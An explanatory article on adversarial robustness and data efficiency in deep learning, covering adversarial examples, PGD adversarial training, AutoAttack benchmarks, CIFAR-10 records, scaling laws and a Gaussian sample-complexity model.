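# Adversarial Robustness and Data Efficiency as Open Problems in Deep Learning Theory

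## The two problems and the terms they use

Deep learning is the training of neural networks on large collections of examples. These networks are functions with many layers and often billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Theorists have studied two of their weaknesses since the 2010s. First, a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Second, networks need far more examples than people do to learn comparable skills. The less data a learner needs, the higher its data efficiency.

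The standard illustration of the first weakness is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the photograph, which Google's classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on the network's internal scale. The output changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. People see no difference between the two images. The change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018).

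The second weakness is poor data efficiency. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), while a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). The ratio is more than 100,000 to one, or about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but that paper and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) both put the gap at three to four.

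### What a network learns from

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. The correct label for x is y. Theorists assume that the pairs (x, y) are drawn at random from a probability distribution called the data distribution. Developers never have the full distribution, so they train the model on a finite sample, the training set, and evaluate it on a separate sample, the test set.

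Most theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. If a hospital trains a model on scans from one machine and uses it on scans from another, the distributions differ and the usual guarantees no longer apply. An attacker creates a worse version of this problem, because the altered inputs depend on the model. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) make this point about spam in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Senders rewrite their messages in response to the filter, so the data change.

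A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 4.6 for 1%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training set, but developers want a low expected loss over the whole distribution. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the expected loss and the average training loss. A model generalises well when its expected loss is low. A small gap alone doesn't show this, since a model that guesses at random has almost no gap. A model overfits when it matches its training examples ever more closely while its performance on new ones gets worse.

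Labelled data are inputs paired with their correct answers, usually supplied by a person. Unlabelled data are the inputs alone. A hospital may hold a million scans but diagnoses for only a few thousand. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, also describes self-supervised learning, in which the learner extracts labels from the data themselves. Language models learn this way, since the next token of a text serves as the label for the tokens before it. The trillions of tokens in the comparison above therefore needed no annotators. Depending on the field, "too little data" can mean a shortage of text or of experts' time to label examples.

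### Error with and without an attacker

Ordinary error is the probability that the classifier gets a fresh input wrong:

$$P[f(x) \neq y].$$

For robust error, let U(x) be the perturbation set of x, meaning every altered version of x that the attacker may submit. Then robust error is

$$P[\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } f(z) \neq y].$$

A photograph counts fully towards the robust error if the classifier fails on any permitted version z, even if it classifies a million others correctly.

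Robust error is never smaller than ordinary error if U(x) contains x, meaning the attacker may leave the input unchanged. When f gets x wrong, z = x is already a failure in U(x), so every ordinary mistake is also a robust mistake. If a model misclassifies 6 of 100 test images unchanged and another 40 after some allowed change, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 54%. The inequality can fail if the attacker must change the input, because every allowed change might correct a mistake.

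The meaning of robustness depends largely on the choice of U(x). *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists the usual ways to measure a change: the number of altered features (ℓ0), the sum of the changes (ℓ1), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) and the largest single change (ℓ∞). A common limit for small colour images is an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between a colour's lowest and highest brightness. Other fields need different limits. For example, Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker can add content to a PDF file that carries malware but cannot feasibly remove it.

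The formula also assumes that y remains the right answer for everything in U(x). Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on handwritten digits, much larger than the change to the panda image. They justified this by noting that each pixel in the digits means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead define an adversarial perturbation as one that changes the model's output, whether or not the original output was correct. The two definitions agree on every input that the model first gets right.

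Robust error is hard to measure because U(x) contains far too many images to test one by one. Researchers instead use attack algorithms to search U(x) for a z that the model misclassifies. Finding one proves that the model is not robust at x, but a weak attack can miss one that exists. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### How small changes add up

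The simplest classifier with adversarial examples is a linear one. It multiplies each of the d input values by a weight, adds up the products into a score w·x, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. If the attacker adds a change η to the input, the score moves by w·η. Suppose no entry of η may exceed ε in size. The attacker can then treat each entry separately, adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Every term pushes the same way, and the largest possible shift is

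$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\eta \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value by ε moves the score by about 0.0003. Changes to all the values can add up to about 0.96, though no pixel changes visibly. In logistic regression, which turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a score of 0.96 corresponds to 72% confidence. The attacker can therefore change the predicted class of any image classified with less than 72% confidence.

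Random noise has a much smaller effect. If the sign of each change is chosen by coin toss, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. That factor does not depend on the size of the weights as long as they are equal. It grows with the number of inputs, which is why a model can tolerate heavy noise and still fail against an attacker.

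Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that, when the average size of the weights is fixed, the shift grows in proportion to the number of dimensions while the largest change to any pixel stays the same. (If the weights shrink so that the vector w keeps a constant length, the worst-case shift still grows, but only as √d.) They tested this on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25.

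They then carried the recipe over to deep networks. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it has a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss J rises fastest as the input changes. Their fast gradient sign method needs just one gradient calculation:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. At ε = 0.25 a deep network for digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of so crude a method as evidence that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models.

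That inference is weaker than the arithmetic, which proves only that high dimension is enough to make a *linear* model fragile. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and if the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and there were more bends along the attack direction than along a random one, so those networks are not strictly linear. A looser version of the explanation could survive, since a function can bend many times and still climb fairly steadily. Theorists are still studying particular kinds of deep network, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

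### Counting examples

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. For a target error α and a tolerated failure probability δ, it is the smallest n for which the learner, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n training examples, returns a classifier with error at most α.

A small case shows how such a count works. Let the learner choose among K classifiers, one of which never errs, and let it pick any that fits all n training examples. A classifier with true error above α fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − α)^n, which is no more than e^(−αn). There are fewer than K such classifiers, so the chance that any of them slips through is below K·e^(−αn). This falls to δ once

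$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

For 1,000 classifiers, 5% error and 99% confidence, 231 examples are enough.

The same argument works for robust error if one of the K classifiers never fails under attack and the learner can check every allowed change to each training example. In this toy setting, the guarantee requires no extra training examples. Real networks come from an effectively infinite set of candidates, so a bound based on K doesn't help, and the number of examples needed for low robust error can differ from the number needed for low ordinary error. Xiong and colleagues conclude from their survey that a model both accurate and robust needs more training samples than one that is only accurate, and even more when the inputs have many dimensions. They add that most formal results assume very simple artificial distributions and that most experiments use only images.

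A scaling law answers a similar question by measurement. Researchers train models on different amounts of data, record the loss and fit a curve. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives the form for language models as

$$L = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where D is the amount of training data and B and β are fitted constants. E is the entropy of the text, the part of the loss that no amount of data removes because the next word is never fully predictable. With β = 0.3, a value picked here for illustration, halving the loss above E takes about ten times the data. Nothing in the formula is a guarantee. It describes the models and data that went into the fit, whereas a sample-complexity bound holds for every distribution its assumptions cover, and is often far too pessimistic about any particular one.

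The curve also separates two meanings of data efficiency. One is needing fewer examples to reach a target error. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh, defines sample efficiency this way, by how much data a learner needs to work fluently in a field. The other is learning more from a fixed amount of data. In the BabyLM Challenge, for example, contestants train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, about as much text as a child encounters.

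The same improvement can look very different in the two senses. Suppose a new method halves B in the formula above, again with β = 0.3. With a fixed amount of data, the method halves the loss above the floor. To reach the same loss as before, it needs a tenth of the data. Both descriptions are correct, but a claim of "ten times more data-efficient" may reflect a fairly modest gain in what the model has learned.

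### From spam filters to research programmes

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. Many papers date adversarial examples to 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

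Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the attack to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, in their evasion paper, first published in 2013. Their algorithm starts with a malicious file and repeatedly changes it in the direction that makes the classifier score it as less malicious. If a change takes the file beyond a maximum distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attack easily evaded PDF malware detectors. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library for such tests, includes a visual example in which the attack alters a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classifies it as a 7.

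The name "adversarial examples" comes from a paper published the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label of their choice, and made the image classifier AlexNet label a range of ordinary photographs as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

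Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one network could mislead another, even one trained on different data, though the effect varied. Examples made for one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, although the larger network had made no errors on the unaltered training images. Against one linear classifier, they raised the error from 6.7% to 28.9%. Even so, this was evidence against the idea that each network merely has its own accidental flaws. Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, an early form of adversarial training.

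Research funders came to combine robustness and data needs in the same proposals. One example is a University of Wisconsin–Madison project funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) under award CCF-2046710, which ran from October 2021 to September 2026 with $220,327. NSF describes its aim as proving performance guarantees for learning under adversarial attack or with limited labelled data. The stated reason is that, without adequate theory, deep learning is hard to exploit fully where security matters or resources are short. The pairing also makes sense mathematically. Standard learning theory guarantees a low average error, given enough examples from the distribution on which the model will work. That guarantee doesn't apply when an attacker changes the distribution or when labelled examples are too scarce.

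Other programmes group the problems in much the same way. THEORINET, an NSF-funded collaboration led by Johns Hopkins University, works on robust learning algorithms and on representations that transfer between tasks. NSF's CAREER award to Jason Lee at Berkeley, which runs to May 2027, aims at "reliability and data efficiency", in part by studying when a network can apply what it learned in one field to another and so need fewer labels. China's National Natural Science Foundation, in *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), its project guide for explainable and general AI methods, lists poor robustness, poor interpretability and heavy dependence on data as basic scientific problems of deep learning. These funders list the problems together but do not claim that solving one makes the other harder, which would need a mathematical proof.

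## Robust image classification on CIFAR-10 since 2017

The standard test of adversarial robustness uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Developers train on 50,000 images and test on the other 10,000. The attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255 of its range. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to such changes. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports one that classified 97.88% of the unchanged test images correctly, but almost none of them under the stronger attacks.

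### Training on the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the method that most later work builds on. Instead of the average loss J on unchanged training images, they lowered the largest loss that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} J(\theta, z, y)\Big].$$

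If the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every z in U(x), the network gives the correct label more than half of the probability on every allowed version of the image, so no attack on it can succeed. Confirming this requires a bound on the maximum loss over U(x), but nobody can search all of U(x) to find that maximum.

They approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step in small pieces. (It climbs the loss, despite its name.) Training on one batch of images goes as follows:

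1. Move each image to a random point within its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and shift every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven rounds, with the weights fixed throughout.
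5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the resulting images, this time with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower it.

In symbols, each round of the inner search is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{U(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The search is expensive. With ten rounds, now the usual number, each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

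Step 5 is not obviously valid, because changing the weights also changes which altered image is the worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the true worst point still gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum. Its assumptions don't hold here, because deep networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and the method seemed to work because the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

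They also checked the inner search by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, even though the points PGD reached lay far apart. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture covers only that class of attacks, so a rare, much worse image could still exist somewhere in U(x).

The fast gradient sign method searches for adversarial images with a single large step, which is not thorough enough for training. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on it learned to resist the narrow set of changes it produces but had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a network trained this way at 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. At 4/255, the same training gave 61.58% robust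 accuracy. Network size also matters, since very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, which shows how much measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

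PGD needs a useful gradient to find adversarial examples. A defence can make it fail by removing those examples, or by making the gradient useless while the examples still exist.

A defence can round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the resulting image on the real model. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of substitution in 2018 against defences that destroy the gradient. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

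These adapted attacks defeated many of the defences in the early literature. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists some of them: a training method called distillation, several detectors of adversarial examples, "thermometer encoding" of pixel values and various ways of preprocessing the image. Most had looked strong in their original papers because the attacks used there did not take the defence into account.

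*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* proposed as a defence a small classifier that reads the internal features of a diffusion model (an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures). It reported 71–82% accuracy on unaltered images and much better robustness than an ordinary network, without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) found that the method depends heavily on fresh random noise at test time, and that its robust accuracy drops substantially when the attack averages over that noise.

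Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that results would no longer depend on how well each team tuned its own attack. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to misclassifying the image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. When Croce and Hein re-tested published defences, almost every one scored lower than in its original paper. One training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy of 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack.

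RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its main measure of robustness. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop at test time, because adapted attacks often break them and testing them reliably takes a lot of computation, as Huang and colleagues explain. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that gradient-free attacks did better than AutoAttack against two published defences, CAAA and SODEF. This is a warning sign because an attacker who can see inside a model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular model, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

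### Robust overfitting

With ordinary training, a network can usually memorise its training set without becoming less accurate on new images. Rice and colleagues found that with adversarial training, robust error on new images can rise if training continues too long. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust error on the test set fell to a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), which came after 100 passes through the data. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Robust error also rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs, with perturbations limited to 4/255.

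This cast doubt on much of the apparent progress since 2017. A training method called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, had reported a robust error of 43.4%, and researchers generally took that as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues got 43.2% from plain adversarial training just by stopping at the right moment. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust error went from 44.1% to 50.6%. (They chose the best moment by looking at the test set, which flatters the best figures a little.)

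"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (2020) tested common remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and training on blended or partly masked images. None worked better than stopping training early, and changing the size of the network didn't prevent overfitting. Adding unlabelled images was a partial exception, since it produced better models at some points in training, but results varied widely from one point to the next. Low error on training images and high error on new ones is a typical sign of too little data, and much of the later progress did come from training networks on more images.

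### From 46% to 75%

By 2019, a network trained with additional unlabelled images had reached 59.53% robust accuracy, according to a copy of the RobustBench table, titled *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.1% in 2021 using generated images, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a better generator, and Peng and colleagues added 0.38 points by redesigning the network. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024.

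Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report the highest robust accuracy, 75.28%, in *MeanSparse*, with 93.63% clean accuracy. They took the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, froze its weights and inserted an extra operation before each activation function, the nonlinear step in a layer. The operation replaces an internal feature with its average over the training set if the two are close. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points.

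This record calls for some caution because the method masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues openly say. It replaces a range of values with a constant, which makes the gradient zero there, and many failed defences worked the same way. They ran two checks on a much smaller network. Under the Square attack, which needs no gradients, adding the method still raised robust accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also wrote an adapted attack that avoids changes the new operation would block. It lowered robust accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the original network's 51.56%. Both results are encouraging, but the adapted attack was not run on the record model, so the 1.57 points the method added there are less certain than the 73.71% the model reached without it.

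No later model has clearly passed MeanSparse. Wu, Song and colleagues came closest in a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with a model that reaches 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. Their model is a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and it has no added operation that masks gradients. Someone who wanted a robust CIFAR-10 classifier might reasonably prefer it to MeanSparse, since its clean accuracy is 2.13 points higher and its robust accuracy is 0.31 points lower. MeanSparse still led RobustBench in July 2026, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), and the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

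### Generated training images

Wang and colleagues used an existing diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to generate up to 50 million new images, then combined these with the originals for adversarial training. In results collected by Huang and colleagues, a medium-sized network trained without generated images reached 55.27% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network of similar size reached 63.35% with one million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million. Training also increased from 200 to 2,400 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training set), so the improvement can't be attributed to the generated images alone.

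By these figures, of the 29.5 points gained between 2017 and the record, roughly 9.5 came from better training methods without generated images, 12 from generated images together with longer training, 6.4 from larger networks and still more images, and 1.6 from MeanSparse. The division is approximate because the 2017 figure comes from PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and because the networks differ.

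Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs each time, varying only the share of generated images in the training mix, and measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
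| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The gain of almost 17 points probably overstates the effect for other networks. Vision transformers need a lot of data, and Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, so the network in the first row was trained on the same 50,000 images a thousand times and had ample opportunity to overfit. Still, the network in the last row, which was trained without any real photographs, was almost as robust as the one trained on the best mixture.

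The diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its images required no new data collection. Earlier work mostly attributed their benefit to their quality. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the main factor and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also show that the diffusion model's internal features are useful. When they trained a classifier on the original photographs alone but pushed its features to resemble the diffusion model's, clean accuracy rose from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The diffusion model had evidently learned something useful from the photographs that adversarial training alone had not.

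These results neither confirm nor contradict theoretical bounds on sample complexity, because those bounds count independent examples from the data distribution, and 50 million images derived from 50,000 photographs are not independent examples. Generated images also haven't closed the gap between accuracy under attack on training data and on test data. Amini and colleagues used one of the PGD versions from AutoAttack to attack Peng and colleagues' network, which had been trained with 50 million generated images. Under this attack, the network correctly classified 93.44% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 73.87% of the test images.

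### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this recipe could go. They trained eight networks from one family, WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions they used each image only once, so that a larger training set always meant new images. They also varied image quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero when the two match. Their seven sets of images ranged from 35.54, which is poor, to 1.65. One of the scaling laws they fitted was

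$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\gamma},$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The loss L combines performance on clean and attacked images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Worse images raise both the part of the loss that more data can remove and the floor that remains. The fitted curve also predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images that had played no part in the fit.

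According to the fit, earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their training sets. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this using the same computing budget as Wang and colleagues. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' network, which had 267 million weights. With a larger budget and 300 million different generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%.

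They then extrapolated to an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, where only the floor E remains, corresponding to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. Their own best model took just over 10^21. The details of an extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude deserve little trust, and the curve describes only WideResNets with one training recipe. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues may well follow a different curve. But the practical conclusion, that scaling up the same methods won't solve the problem, doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

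People also misclassify some attacked images, which may explain why robust accuracy has a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. The people averaged about 64% on these images, and GPT-4 scored 44%. The study assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, which would bring their average accuracy on the full test set to 90.46%.

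Many of these images no longer matched their labels. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that looked like a different class, and most of the participants made the same mistake as the network. The rest were too ambiguous to classify. So the assumption built into robust error, that the original label stays correct for everything in U(x), fails for about 7% of the test set.

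The study was small, its participants were its authors, and the attacks targeted a network rather than people. The close match between 90.46% and the fitted ceiling could be partly luck. The invalid images are harder to dismiss, and they make 100% the wrong target for this benchmark. A classifier that scored 97% would have to assign labels such as "horse" to some pictures in which people see no horse. Even against a target of 90%, the record is about 15 points short.

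Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images, which raises their model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But which images are invalid depends on the model under attack, because AutoAttack changes images differently for each network. The paper also cites Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. If that continues, the share of invalid images will grow as models improve, and the benchmark will need a new definition of an allowed change.

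The limit of 8/255 is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it. The best model of Huang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 91.74% at 2/255 and 72.03% at 8/255. Robust accuracy falls quickly beyond the limit used in training. A small network that Amini and colleagues tested dropped from 49.12% at 8/255 to 11.97% at 16/255. Robustness also doesn't carry over fully to other kinds of change. Under a limit of 0.5 on straight-line (ℓ2) distance, the model of Huang and colleagues scored 73.68%, while the RobustBench leader for that kind of attack scores 87.28%.

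### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard models do. Papers on robustness rarely show how many more, because they compare new models with earlier robust ones. Bunzel set out to measure the difference for all 186 models on RobustBench, across four combinations of dataset and attack.

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models depends on which ordinary model is the baseline, and Bunzel used five. Four come from the public leaderboards of Papers with Code: the best model (99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10), the median model, the median of the top ten, and the best model up to the year in which the robust one appeared. The fifth is an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one, which comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Published figures for exactly the same architecture existed for only 90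 of the models, so Bunzel substituted a related architecture for another 94. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
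| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the gap also reflects better architectures and, in some cases, far more training data. The column for related architectures appears to include a CIFAR-10 baseline in its CIFAR-100 comparison. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. VanillaBench uses exactly that figure for the same substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. The last column is more reliable, although for CIFAR-100 it is based on only ten models.

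All these averages also include models from as early as 2018, so they reflect the history of the field more than the accuracy that robust models lose now. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 limit trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points, about half the average gap for all models under that limit. The gap has narrowed similarly in comparisons within one architecture. In 2017 the network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. The medium-sized network that Wang and colleagues trained with 20 million generated images has 92.44% accuracy, 3.6 points below the 96.0% of its ordinary counterpart, though the ordinary network was trained without generated images and might have done better with them. Wang's network is also far more robust than Mądry's. Theorists disagree about whether some loss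 is unavoidable. On CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many training photographs, even the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by 21.21 points.

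## A simple model in which robustness needs more data

Adversarially trained networks have higher robust accuracy on training images than on new ones, which suggests that they were trained on too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to prove that robustness can need more data than standard accuracy does.

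### Two Gaussian clouds

The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, equal to yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each number, so the inputs form two clouds centred at θ and −θ. Here θ is a vector unknown to the learner, not a network's weights as in earlier formulas. Its Euclidean length is √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise level σ is of order d^(1/4).

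Suppose d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and σ² = √d ≈ 55.4. The noise on each coordinate then has a standard deviation of 7.4, while the signal is about 1, so a single coordinate reveals little about the class. But a classifier that combined all 3,072 coordinates by taking the sign of θ·x, with the true θ, would almost never make a mistake, because the score y θ·x would average 3,072 with a standard deviation of 413.

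Schmidt and colleagues proved three things about this model, for an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε:

- If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, with high probability.
- For 99% robust accuracy, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, for ε up to 1/4.
- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can do appreciably better under attack than guessing.

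For a fixed ε, the number of training examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, while clean accuracy still needs only one. If ε is below ¼d^(−1/4), or about 0.03 at this dimension, one example is enough for both.

### Where the extra examples go

The classifier behind the first two results is very simple. It multiplies each training input by its label and averages:

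$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

Multiplying each example by its label turns both clouds into one cloud around θ, so w equals θ plus noise with variance σ²/n in each coordinate. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x.

For a fresh input, the score y w·x has mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. An attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the |w_i|, as for any linear classifier. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the resulting error formulas, which in terms of accuracy are

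$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),\qquad \text{robust} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

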